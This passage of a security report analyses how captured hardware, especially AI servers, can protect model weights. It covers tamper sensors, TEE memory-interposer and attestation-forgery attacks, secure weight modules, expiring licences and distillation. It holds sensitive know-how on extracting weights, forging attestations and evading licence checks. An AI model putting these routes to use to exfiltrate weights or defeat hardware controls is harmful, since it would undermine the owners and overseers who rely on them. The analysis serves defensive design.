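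The designer could require two sensors to agree before the device responds. If their false alarms were independent, a device would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of losing its secrets by mistake in a year, and the fleet would lose fewer than one device a century. But if each sensor misses 10 percent of real attacks, the pair misses 19 percent. For a fleet that loses two devices a year to captors, the extra misses cost

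2 × 0.09 × 20 = 3.6 units a year

That is still less than the 10 units the second sensor saves. The calculation fails if one cold night can set off both sensors.

The right response also depends on what the owner is trying to prevent. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers AI chips that could enforce agreements about how people use them. When such a chip detects tampering, it should delete its data and keys if the aim is to prevent data theft, but it has to disable itself permanently if the aim is to stop its holder from breaking an agreement. In the second case, every false alarm permanently disables a working chip, and keeping false positives rare is one of the paper's design goals.

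### A commander, a radio order or a sensor

A commander on the spot can tell a repair technician from an intruder and can keep the last radio working until the crew has sent its report. But the commander may be dead, busy flying a damaged aircraft, or wrong about what is still aboard. An automatic sensor can work after the crew has gone, but it can't detect why someone is opening the case, and it won't react if the captor uses the machine without opening it.

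Headquarters may know better than the crew what is coming, and if nobody is aboard, it may be the only one able to decide. But its order has to reach the equipment, and a captor can jam the radio link or put the device in a metal box that blocks the signal. If Iran jammed the link to the RQ-170 drone, as it claimed, an order sent over that link to erase the drone's data would not have got through.

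The owner can reverse the arrangement, so that the device works only while it keeps receiving permission. Petrie and Aarne describe a version in which AI chips would need occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. They also suggest that each chip frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate if it stops. If the cause is only a broken cable, investigating is much cheaper than destroying the chip, but an investigation is little use if the chip is already in another country.

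| Trigger | If someone jams communications | How an enemy could provoke it |
|---|---|---|
| Commander on the spot | Can act, but with less information | Pretend to attack |
| Order by radio | The order does not arrive | Forge the order |
| Permission that expires | The device erases or locks itself | Jam the link until the permission expires |
| Automatic sensor | Works normally | Cause the cold, shock or voltage that sets it off |

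The owner has to choose how long a permission lasts. Suppose an enemy can jam a region for up to 48 hours, and a captor needs 72 hours to extract the secret. A permission that lasts 60 hours will outlast the jamming and expire before the captor succeeds. If the enemy can keep jamming for a week, any permission long enough to outlast the jamming will also give the captor enough time to extract the secret.

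An enemy who provokes alarms may want only to put the equipment out of action. If American crews had thrown their cipher machines overboard whenever a hostile boat came close, North Korea could have ended each patrol without firing a shot. An enemy can also choose the moment when losing the equipment would do the most harm. In the earlier example, *C* was 1. For a radar guiding the defence of a city during an air raid, *C* might be 40, and the threshold would then be 40/(40 + 20), or 67 percent. The threshold for destroying the radar's secrets should be low in a warehouse and high during the raid, so its operators need a way to change it. They should also make sure that no single order can disable every radar at once.

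### Disabling a nuclear weapon

Both errors would be extremely serious with a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its public handbook on nuclear matters, cites what insiders call the "always/never rule," which requires that the weapon always work when the president authorizes its use and never detonate otherwise.

Some American weapons have a command disablement system, which lets a person disable essential components without violence. Some have an active protection system, which senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them.

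The automatic system is the more destructive one, which fits the threshold for triggering it. Someone who has reached the critical components has already got past the guards, so an innocent explanation is unlikely. A person may need to act earlier, when the danger is less certain, and may be standing next to the weapon.

A third feature, the permissive action link, is a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching the weapon without a code. It lets the guards wait longer, because a captor who takes a locked weapon cannot readily use it. Public accounts describe later versions that disable the weapon after too many wrong codes, after which it must go back to the factory. This protects against guessing, but someone with access to the keypad could also use it to disable the weapon on purpose.

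Nuclear weapons also contain a part that disables them without a sensor, a battery or anybody's decision. A *weaklink* is a component that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails in an accident such as a fire before the electrical barriers around the firing system do. To keep it from failing in normal use, designers leave a wide margin between normal conditions and those that break it. Normal conditions can include temperatures from −118 to 68 °C, according to the Department of Defense. Weaklinks are meant to prevent accidental detonation and would not stop a patient captor, who can avoid heating the weapon.

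Commanders have worried that enemies could exploit features that disable or destroy a weapon. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes General Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command, from Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*. Power objected to any mechanism for recalling or destroying a missile after launch, because people who knew about it could use it to "dud" the weapon. The technology was familiar, since missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that controllers could set off by radio. His objection is strongest when one secret command works on the whole force, and weaker against a system like command disablement if a person has to activate it separately on each weapon.

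### Electronics that disintegrate on command

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, tried to develop hardware that could disappear. DARPA's *This Web Feature Will Disappear in 5 Seconds* (2013) announced the program, called Vanishing Programmable Resources (VAPR). Radios and sensors had become so cheap that troops left them scattered across battlefields, where an enemy could collect and study them. DARPA's *Vanishing Programmable Resources* called for electronics that performed about as well as commercial products but could vanish "in a controlled, triggerable manner".

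Several contractors used glass to destroy chips. IBM received $3.45 million to develop chips on a glass base that would shatter when a radio signal triggered a fuse or a reactive metal layer, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *This Chip Will Self Destruct (If DARPA Can Get It To)*. PARC, a research company owned by Xerox, demonstrated a similar chip in September 2015. The blogger Peter Lobner writes that PARC's chip sat on toughened glass with stress locked inside it. On a remote command, a small resistor heated the glass, which shattered within ten seconds and destroyed the chip.

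DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) reports that by the end of fiscal year 2016 the program had built complete working microsystems that operated reliably for more than 100 hours and then vanished on command within 30 seconds. A hundred hours is long enough for a sensor that troops leave behind for a few days, but a military radio would have to go for years without shattering by mistake.

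A device that vanishes in 30 seconds lets its owner wait almost until the captor arrives. Destroying the device also protects the chip's design, which erasing a key does not. But the destruction is permanent, so each false alarm destroys a usable device. A captor may also be able to block a radio trigger. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a suggestion that the technology would have prevented the transfer of secrets from the helicopter at Abbottabad. It might have protected the electronics, but the secrets that outside experts noticed were in the shape and surface of the tail.

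The program's materials were stronger than its managers had expected, and in October 2015 DARPA began a related project, ICARUS, to build entire aircraft from them. DARPA (2015) asked for small delivery vehicles that would vanish after dropping their cargo. According to Lobner, they were to glide up to 150 km, deliver about 1.4 kg within 10 metres of a target, and disintegrate within four hours of delivery or 30 minutes of exposure to sunlight. PARC and DZYNE Technologies won contracts in 2016.

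VAPR received $9 million in each of fiscal years 2016 and 2017. For 2017, DARPA planned to begin commercial-scale production of the vanishing materials and to review designs for the delivery vehicle. The 2018 budget request included no money for VAPR under the same heading. The research may simply have finished as planned, but there is little public evidence that the armed forces later issued vanishing electronics as standard equipment.

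## Would today's AI servers keep their weights from a captor?

If a captor extracts an AI model's weights from a server, the company can't repair the damage by issuing new keys, because the weights themselves are the secret. The captor's chances of extracting them depend mainly on whether the server was running when it was taken and where the owner kept the encryption key for its drives.

### From the drive to the accelerator

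An AI server has ordinary processors (CPUs) with a large main memory, and several accelerators that do most of the model's arithmetic. Many accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company NVIDIA. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, used a machine with two AMD CPUs and eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Each H100 has 80 GB of its own memory, for a total of 640 GB. A hypothetical model with 200 billion two-byte weights would take up 400 GB, so it would have to be spread over several GPUs.

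The weights get there in four steps:

1. A file on a drive holds the weights. A careful owner encrypts it.
2. The CPU reads the file into main memory and decrypts it, so the disk key has to be in memory too.
3. The CPU sends the weights to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's main parts.
4. Each GPU keeps its share in its own memory and rereads it constantly while the model is in use.

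Without special protection, the weights are readable from the second step on. A captor who takes a running server with an administrator logged in may only need to copy a file. If nobody is logged in, the captor can try a cold-boot attack on the main memory to recover the 32-byte disk key, which is enough to unlock all 400 GB.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates and encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's operator should not be able to read it. Chipmakers developed the current server versions mainly for cloud computing, where customers run virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, on another company's hardware. That company's control software can normally read everything inside the virtual machines. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, while Intel's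 older SGX protects part of a single program.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that a small separate processor on the AMD chip generates a random key for each virtual machine. Encryption engines on the chip encrypt what the virtual machine writes to main memory and decrypt what it reads back. The data is readable only inside the CPU, and the key is lost when the machine loses power. The trusted execution environment does not encrypt the drives, so software in the virtual machine has to do that.

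The owner also needs to know that a distant server has this protection, so the chip provides attestation, a signed statement about what hardware and software is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the virtual machine's software at startup and signs it with a key derived from secrets that AMD put into the chip during manufacture. The owner's computer checks the signature against AMD's certificates.

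*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) says the owner can make this check before sending the virtual machine any decryption keys. The owner then never has to store the disk key in the server, and a captor who takes the server while it is switched off gets only encrypted files.

NVIDIA's confidential computing feature extends the TEE from the CPU to the GPU. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report, agrees on a session key with the GPU, and encrypts the data it sends over PCIe. NVIDIA measured a transfer rate of about 4 GB per second with this encryption on the H100. At that rate, the 400 GB model would take at least 100 seconds to load over a single connection. The GPU then calculates at close to its normal speed, because it works on decrypted data.

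### Enclosed in the package, but not encrypted

The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in the same sealed package as the processor. NVIDIA writes that this memory "is considered secure against everyday physical attack tools and is not encrypted". The weights are therefore unencrypted in HBM for as long as the model is loaded.

Gu and colleagues write that code and data must ultimately be in readable form in the GPU's memory. This is true of the H100, but it need not be true of every GPU. CPUs with a TEE encrypt their main memory and decrypt the data only inside the chip, and a GPU could do the same if its encryption engines could keep up with HBM.

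The packaging makes the memory hard to probe. Gu and colleagues note that a captor would have to get through protective layers and dense wiring, with a high chance of ruining the silicon. In the terms used for security modules, this is tamper resistance without tamper response. NVIDIA describes no sensor that would erase the weights if somebody opened the package.

Spreading the weights over several GPUs makes the captor's work harder. Suppose a captor has a 50 percent chance of reading one GPU's memory before destroying it, and the model occupies all eight GPUs. The chance of getting every share from one server is

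0.5⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4 percent

But if the captor has five running servers with the same model divided in the same way, they need to succeed only once with each share. The chance of getting the whole model is then

(1 − 0.5⁵)⁸ ≈ 78 percent

The 50 percent figure is invented, and nobody has published a real one. Captors can also improve their chances by practising on GPUs they have bought.

The public evidence is less clear for newer GPUs. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) compares Hopper, the H100's generation, with its successor, Blackwell. When a virtual machine uses eight Hopper GPUs, the data they exchange over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, is unencrypted, but Blackwell encrypts it. The white paper mentions keys for "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which is too vague to establish that Blackwell encrypts its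 HBM.

NVIDIA says its next platform, Vera Rubin, extends confidential computing across a full rack of 72 GPUs. StorageReview describes it as having "every bus encrypted in transit". A bus connects components, so this doesn't show whether the memory inside each package is encrypted either.

### Taken switched off, or taken running

| State of the server | What the captor can reach |
|---|---|
| Off, disk key held elsewhere | Encrypted files |
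| Off, disk key stored in the server | The weights, if the captor can extract the key or make the server unlock itself |
| Running, no confidential computing | The weights, through the operating system or from main memory |
| Running, with confidential computing | Encrypted main memory, and unencrypted weights inside the H100 packages |

The table assumes that the owner encrypted the drives and that the contents of a switched-off server's main memory have faded. With a TEE, any traces left in memory would be encrypted anyway.

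Restarting a captured GPU is unlikely to help the captor. NVIDIA says the H100's firmware, its built-in control software, clears the GPU's memory when it starts in confidential mode and again when the virtual machine shuts down. A captor also can't pull out the HBM and put it in another computer, as researchers did with ordinary memory modules. Cooling the package, cutting the power and reading the memory with laboratory equipment would get around the firmware, but would require the same difficult work inside the package. The cold-boot experiments on older computers do not show how long HBM would keep its contents.

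A captor who wants the weights from a running server therefore has to keep it powered, probably where it stands. While it runs, they may be able to use the model through its normal interface without seeing the weights, just as the holder of a working security module can use its keys.

The captor can also look for a flaw in the software inside the virtual machine. Asad and colleagues point out that attestation proves which code the server loaded but not that the code is correct. An ordinary bug could expose the weights without any attack on the hardware.

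### Three attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on TEEs: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail came weeks after the other two. The details of the Intel processors come from the company's response, *TEE.fail* (2025).

| Attack | Intel processors affected | What the device does |
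|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | 3rd Gen Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory |
| WireTap | 3rd Gen Xeon, with DDR4 memory | Records encrypted memory traffic |
| TEE.fail | 4th and 5th Gen Xeon and Xeon 6, with DDR5 memory | Records encrypted memory traffic |

TEE.fail is the attack that matters most for AI servers because it works on recent machines. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000. The attacker needs physical access and control of the server's operating system, and a captor can have both. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the attack time at 15 minutes.

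Chuang and colleagues extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel server with all its security updates. This key certifies the keys that sign attestation reports, so anyone who has it can make any computer appear to be a genuine, protected Intel machine. They also extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature keeps the cloud company's software from seeing even the encrypted data, but it doesn't protect against a device attached to the memory connection.

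They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose computers share a master key for private transactions. They took one computer's private key from its TEE and used it to obtain the master key, without forging any attestation. This is their closest result to stealing a disk key from an AI server, though the programs that handle disk keys work differently.

### Why the encryption repeats itself

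The attacks all exploit the *deterministic* encryption that server CPUs use for memory. Until the key changes, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognize a repeated value without being able to decrypt it.

Suppose a program signs messages with a 256-bit secret key. To save time, it prepares a table of 16 values and looks up one for every four bits of the key. An observer who has learned to recognize the 16 encrypted entries can see which one the program reads each time. Each lookup reveals four bits, so 64 lookups reveal all 256. Chuang and colleagues used this principle to obtain Intel's key from a single signing operation.

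The same trick would work badly on the weights. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each holding eight two-byte weights, and eight weights have too many possible combinations of values for an observer to compile a dictionary of them. A captor who can only record traffic would do better to go after the disk key. Battering RAM also redirects memory accesses, so this limit does not necessarily apply to it.

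The PCIe connection in the same server does not have this weakness. NVIDIA encrypts its traffic using a number that changes with every message, so identical messages look different once encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur call repeated ciphertext on such a connection "unacceptable" because an attacker could learn from it.

Intel once protected memory in a similar way. SGX on personal computers varied the encryption with every write, but it supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Varying the encryption means storing and checking a changing value for every small block of memory, which takes up space and time. For servers, Intel switched to deterministic encryption so that it could protect up to 1 TB. According to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), Intel has discontinued the older version, partly for performance reasons.

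### What a forged attestation gives a captor

TEE.fail also affects NVIDIA's attestation, although nobody extracted a key from an NVIDIA chip. The system relied on the CPU's attestation to tie the GPU to the same protected machine. Chuang and colleagues had already forged the CPU's attestation, so they could take a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer and present it as their own. They then ran an AI chat program without any TEE protection while passing NVIDIA's check.

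An AI company that trusted such a check might send the disk key, or the weights themselves, to an unprotected machine. This danger is serious, but it concerns secrets the owner has not yet sent. Chuang and colleagues did not extract weights from a captured server's GPUs, and their attack does not reach into the GPU package.

A captor would also have to switch off an ordinary server to install an interposer, because its memory modules can't be changed while it is running. Switching it off destroys the virtual machine's key and clears the weights from the GPUs. When the server restarts, it needs the disk key from the owner, who can refuse to send it. These attacks are therefore more useful to a dishonest host who installs the interposer before a customer loads the model than to a captor who arrives afterwards.

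The owner may not refuse in time, though. If a computer at headquarters automatically sends the disk key to any machine that passes attestation, the captor only has to restart the server and reconnect it before somebody blocks the request. In 2001 NSA needed up to 15 hours to replace nearly all the EP-3E's captured keys. An AI company that reacted as fast might still be too late to stop an attack that takes minutes. Changing the disk key later would not help, because the captor would still have the old encrypted file and its key.

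### What Intel and AMD promise

A threat model states which attacks a product should withstand. Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier position that such physical attacks are outside its threat model. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to provide mitigations because the attacks are outside its threat model too.

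Asad and colleagues explain that SEV-SNP's threat model distrusts the cloud company as the operator of the software but trusts it, as the physical host, not to attack the hardware. That trust is defensible in the cloud, where guards and locked doors keep strangers away from the machines. After a capture, however, the captor becomes the physical host. A TEE may still protect the weights from a captor who lacks the skill or equipment to attack it, but its makers have not promised that it will.

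The companies' promises are also inconsistent. NVIDIA's August 2025 white paper aims to protect against basic physical attacks, such as interposers on PCIe and DDR memory. But it leaves protecting main memory to the CPU makers, who had excluded interposers from the attacks they defend against. TEE.fail became public two months later. NVIDIA itself excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", which presumably include opening a GPU package.

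AMD has started to protect against one kind of physical attack. Its firmware now checks at startup whether several addresses lead to the same place in memory, and records the check in the attestation. Asad and colleagues describe this as a response to BadRAM, an earlier attack. The check does not stop a device that only records traffic.

### An attack without an interposer

In 2026 Shen and Qin showed that an attacker could forge AMD attestations using software alone. Their attack works on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with SEV-SNP.

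AMD gives every version of its security firmware a different signing key. The chip derives each key by applying a one-way function repeatedly to a secret root value, with more repetitions for older firmware. An attacker who exploits a known flaw in old firmware can therefore get that version's key but not the keys of later versions, because nobody can reverse the function.

Shen and Qin obtained the root value itself. They used a firmware flaw, which AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details, to run their own code on the chip's security processor. They then exploited a lack of write protection on the chip's fuses, which store permanent values. With the root value, they could calculate the signing key for any firmware version, including a fully updated one.

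The attacker must fully control the host's software and be able to replace its firmware, which a captor can readily do. NVIDIA's description of the H100 lists Milan among the CPUs suitable for confidential computing, so the attack may affect some AI servers. An owner can protect against it by refusing to send keys to any Milan machine. This attack, too, produces a forged attestation, and Shen and Qin did not read weights from a GPU.

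### Proving who holds the machine

Intel has indicated that an update can't repair the memory encryption of its current CPUs. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix, so the defences proposed so far try to establish who has the machine. Sakurai compares five of them.

| Defence | Who confirms where the machine belongs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud company registered with AMD | AMD processors only |
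| Intel's POE | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| DCEA | A cloud company, using a separate security chip or a software version of one | Slower, and adds a component that someone could attack |
| Proof of Cloud | A group of organizations that keep a shared register | Costly checks, such as visits to the machine |
| TEE Anchor | Any organization with its own machines | Depends on that organization's physical security |

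TEE Anchor is Sakurai's own proposal, so the comparison may favour it. It relies on the unique identification number in every CPU. The organization signs a certificate for each of its chips, and whoever checks an attestation also checks that the number in it matches one of these certificates. A thief who has extracted a key from their own server can still forge reports, but the chipmaker's certificate ties that key to a chip the organization never approved. In Sakurai's tests on Intel processors, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

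These defences are useful against an outsider who buys a server for the attack. A captured server is a harder case because its certificate is genuine. Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organization's machines, and a capture breaks that assumption.

If a chip is captured, the owner can revoke its certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD. Revocation resembles supersession in that it stops the server from obtaining more keys but does not affect weights already in its GPUs.

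Revocation also works only if somebody checks for it. TEE Anchor makes the check optional, although the check adds almost no delay. NVIDIA lets isolated sites verify its GPUs without connecting to the company's servers, but warns that the sites' revocation data may be out of date. A remote military base might use such a system, and could go on accepting a captured machine until that data was updated.

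## Could purpose-built hardware protect AI weights after capture?

The package around an H100 GPU is hard to open, but nothing inside it erases the weights if someone opens it. Two recent proposals would put AI accelerators in tamper-responsive enclosures, much as banks do with the processors that hold their cryptographic keys. A third proposal relies mainly on a guarded building.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores and runs a model. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures as part of their plan for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), which would let owners of AI chips prove how they use the chips. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would confine a company's most valuable models to an isolated zone called a weight enclave.

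| | Secure weight module | FlexHEG enclosure | SL5 weight enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | The weights and all computation on them | Anything from one chip to a whole data centre | Every system with direct access to the weights, in one facility |
| Trigger for erasure | Intrusion sensors, still to be specified | A damaged mesh, or abnormal radiation, voltage, light or temperature | None named |
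| Assumed attacker | A state with ample resources | Companies and states, including the chips' owner | About 1,000 experts with up to $1 billion |
| Status | Not built as of July 2026 | Similar enclosures exist for small security modules, but not for accelerators | Preliminary draft |

### A sealed device that only runs the model

A trusted execution environment (TEE) depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The secure weight module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It would only take an input, run the model and return an output. Gekker and colleagues think a device this simple might allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has certain properties. Formal verification is probably impractical for a commercial GPU with billions of transistors.

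One proposal is to divide the chip's memory in two. One part would hold the weights and accept data only once, while the other would hold inputs, intermediate results and outputs. Fixed pathways between the two would keep the weights from leaking into the part a user can reach. A separate circuit would continuously check that the chip performed only permitted operations.

Memory that accepts data only once may conflict with zeroization. If the restriction is permanent, a tamper sensor cannot overwrite the weights, so the designer would have to encrypt them and destroy the key instead. If the restriction lasts only until the next restart, overwriting might still be possible. Gekker and colleagues want the module to zeroize itself, but leave the method to a future specification. They want that specification to go beyond FIPS 140-3, which was not written with state attackers explicitly in mind.

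So far, the module exists only as a list of research projects. Leading firms have estimated that tamper resistance against state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years from production. The experts who helped rank the agenda's priorities placed the module eighth in importance but not among the ten most cost-effective.

### Enclosures meant for treaties

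FlexHEG is mainly meant to verify agreements about AI, such as one between two countries to limit the size of their training runs. A small "guarantee processor" beside each accelerator would check that the owner kept to the limit, and an enclosure would stop the owner from tampering with the processor. Much like a captor, the owner would have the machine, plenty of time and perhaps a government laboratory.

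To break such a treaty, however, a country might have to modify thousands or millions of accelerators, while a captor who wants weights may need to open only one enclosure. Petrie and Aarne make this distinction themselves. An enclosure could therefore be good enough for a treaty but too weak to protect a model.

Proposed designs use sensors similar to those in existing security modules. Several sensors could each trigger the tamper response independently, so an attacker could not prevent it by disabling one part. The hardware could also fill its enclosure with radio waves and monitor changes in how they reflect. Researchers have tested a prototype of this, but only against metal probes.

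They also consider covers based on a physical unclonable function (PUF), which need no battery. Rebuilding a key from such a cover might take seconds, though, and an attacker could do a lot in that time. They would therefore add active sensors that respond within milliseconds while the machine is running.

The flexHEG prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power use but does not enclose the accelerator. They note that nobody has publicly broken the four devices then on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines, but they think a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures. In April 2025 they hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, the optimistic end of the two to four years they estimated it would take even if integration proved straightforward.

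### A guarded zone in a data centre

Security Level 5 (SL5) is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from AI companies, dated its first draft March 2026. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

A weight enclave contains all the machines that train, run or directly study a protected model. It has no connection to outside networks and runs only software that the company has tested and signed. Visitors pass through a double-door entrance, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers.

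The enclave also limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues do not set a figure, but suppose the limit is 100 kilobytes per second. Sending out a 1 TB model would then take

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days

This defends well against a spy who has broken into the network, but it gives no protection against a captor who can carry the servers out of the building.

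To address that danger, the draft requires tamper protection wherever an accelerator holds readable data, but mentions zeroization only as a possible response. Leaving zeroization optional is reasonable if the guards arrive in time, as the draft seems to assume, because the accelerator then has to resist an attack for only a few minutes. The draft acknowledges that today's commercial accelerators fall short of its requirements and that suitable ones may not be available in time.

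### Heat, repairs and cables

An AI accelerator wrapped in resin, as the IBM 4758 was, would overheat almost at once, because a single package can give off 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater.

Petrie and Aarne discuss two places for the mesh. It can go between the chip and the metal plate that cools it, but the mesh must then be very thin and conduct heat well. Or it can surround both the chip and the plate, but then air or liquid has to pass through the boundary. For air, they suggest a metal-coated foam with no straight path through it, and a radio sensor that would monitor the foam's exact shape. For liquid, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

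A closed loop seems the more promising of these for a large machine, since only heat has to cross the boundary. But for a rack of 72 accelerators at 1,200 watts each, it would have to carry about 86 kilowatts of heat, plus whatever the other equipment gives off. A technician also couldn't reach a leaking pump inside the seal.

Repairs are a problem even without leaks. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected ones, so there were at most about 363 hardware faults. The average time between faults was therefore at least roughly as long as this:

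| Accelerators in one enclosure | Average time between hardware faults |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 years |
| 8 | 10 months |
| 72 | 1 month |

Some of these faults needed only a restart, and others may have been in parts outside the enclosure. Still, breaking a seal every few months for repairs is a risk, since whoever repairs the machine could also alter it. The designer can include spare accelerators so the machine keeps running when some break, or use small enclosures and discard each one when it fails. Small enclosures also limit what an attacker gets by opening one, but they have to fit much more closely around each type of chip.

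Small enclosures also put more cables outside the seal. An H100 can exchange 900 GB per second with neighbouring GPUs over NVLink. If that link leaves the enclosure, the accelerator has to encrypt everything it sends, or a captor could record parts of the model without touching the mesh. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to and from its own memory about 11 percent. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and dedicated encryption circuits might reduce the overhead.

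Power must also cross the boundary. Supplying 1,200 watts at 48 volts takes 25 amps, far more than a thin ribbon threaded between folds of mesh can carry. Small changes in the current can reveal something about the calculations inside, so the designer would probably have to smooth the current within the enclosure.

### Erasing a terabyte

This example assumes that a 1 TB model runs on 16 H100s in two servers. Each GPU holds 62.5 GB of the model unencrypted and can write to its memory at 3 TB per second. A drive holds an encrypted copy of the model, and a small memory inside the enclosure holds the 32-byte key. The drive and key speeds below are also assumptions.

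| What the machine erases | Assumed speed | Time | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disk key | 1 millisecond, including the circuit's reaction | 0.001 seconds | Readable weights in the GPUs |
| The memory of all 16 GPUs at once | 3 TB per second each | 0.02 seconds | The copy on the drive |
| A flash drive | 5 GB per second | 200 seconds | Possibly old data in spare cells |
| A magnetic disk | 200 MB per second | 83 minutes | Possibly data in damaged areas |

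The machine therefore has to both destroy the key and overwrite the GPUs' memory, which together take about a fiftieth of a second. Real GPUs would be somewhat slower, because this estimate assumes 3 TB per second, which is close to their maximum. But even a tenfold slowdown gives only 0.2 seconds, less than the half second that a drill might need to get from the mesh to a chip. Overwriting the drive takes far too long, but the machine can skip that step if the drive never held an unencrypted copy of the weights.

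Any readable copy in the servers' main memory must also be erased. At an assumed 200 GB per second, overwriting a terabyte of memory would take five seconds, which may be too long. A careful design would never put readable weights in main memory. Thiergart and colleagues similarly require that data reach the accelerator encrypted and that only the accelerator decrypt it.

A captor may begin by cutting the power, so each GPU would need enough stored energy to finish overwriting the weights. If a GPU draws 1,200 watts for 0.02 seconds, it needs about 25 joules, roughly the energy required to lift a 1 kg weight by 2.5 metres. A bank of capacitors can supply this. Erasing a large model is therefore much easier than its size suggests, and reliably detecting the intrusion is the harder engineering problem.

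If the GPUs encrypted their own memory, the machine would only have to destroy the keys inside the chips. The encryption would use perhaps 11 percent of the computing power, which would be a lot for a commercial data centre but not for a machine that its owner expects to be captured.

### Permission that expires

An enclosure cannot detect that its surroundings have changed hands. Permission that expires can make up for this, because the owner stops renewing it after a capture. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a version for AI chips called offline licensing:

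1. The owner or a regulator signs a digital licence for a certain amount of computation.
2. The chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can alter.
3. It checks that the licence carries its own device number, so that one licence cannot unlock several chips.
4. It checks that the licence has a higher serial number than the last one it used, so that nobody can use an old licence again.
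5. A meter counts the chip's work, and when the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops.

Intel already has a comparable scheme, On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock features of their processors. Such licensing is meant to control the use of chips, but it does not hide the weights. A chip that has stopped may still hold them for a captor to extract. To protect them, the hardware would also have to destroy the disk key and clear the accelerator's memory when the licence expires.

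The choice of meter also matters more after capture. A licence meant to protect weights should expire after a fixed time, rather than after a set number of clock cycles, the regular pulses that drive a chip. O'Gara and colleagues report an argument for counting cycles because they are easy to track and a good measure of work done. But a captor who leaves the chip idle can make a cycle-based licence last much longer, perhaps indefinitely if the clock can be stopped. A fixed expiry time requires a protected clock with its own battery, and the machine should treat a stopped clock as an attack.

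The drawback is that the model stops working if communications are still down when its permission expires. If permission lasts 24 hours and a remote site loses its link for three days just after a renewal, the site can use the model for the first day but not for the next two. The link may well fail because of a storm or an attack, when the people there need the model most.

The site's recovery time depends on what the machine erased. If it erased every copy of the weights, the owner must resend 1 TB, which takes about 44 hours over a satellite link at 50 megabits per second. If it destroyed only the key and cleared the accelerators, the owner resends the 32-byte key and the machine reloads the model from its drive in a few minutes. Before sending anything, the owner should confirm who is at the other end, because a captor may have kept the link working.

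Another weakness is that every machine in the fleet stops within a day if the office that issues licences goes offline. An enemy might find it easier to attack that one office than the whole fleet. Backup offices would help, but each would need a key for signing licences, and a thief who stole a key could keep captured machines running.

### Using the machine without opening it

A captor who takes a running machine with a user logged in may not need to open it. Mesh sensors, encrypted memory and a minimal interface do not stop someone from typing questions. The main defence is expiring permission, which limits the captor to the hours or days left before it runs out.

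The captor can use this time to copy the model's behaviour by asking it a great many questions and training another model on its answers, a method known as distillation. Gekker and colleagues call distillation an open problem for many uses of AI and say it must be solved before their module can provide its full benefit.

They compare the problem to using cryptographic keys. Researchers spent decades working out how a security module can use a key many times without revealing it. No equivalent theory exists for AI models, and one may be much harder to develop, because every useful answer contains some of what the captor wants.

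The proposed countermeasures slow copying. The module could return only the most likely words instead of the full list of probabilities. It could also withhold the model's intermediate reasoning, add a little random noise to the results, or watch for suspicious series of questions. After a capture, that last check has to run inside the enclosure, because the owner's monitoring system no longer receives anything.

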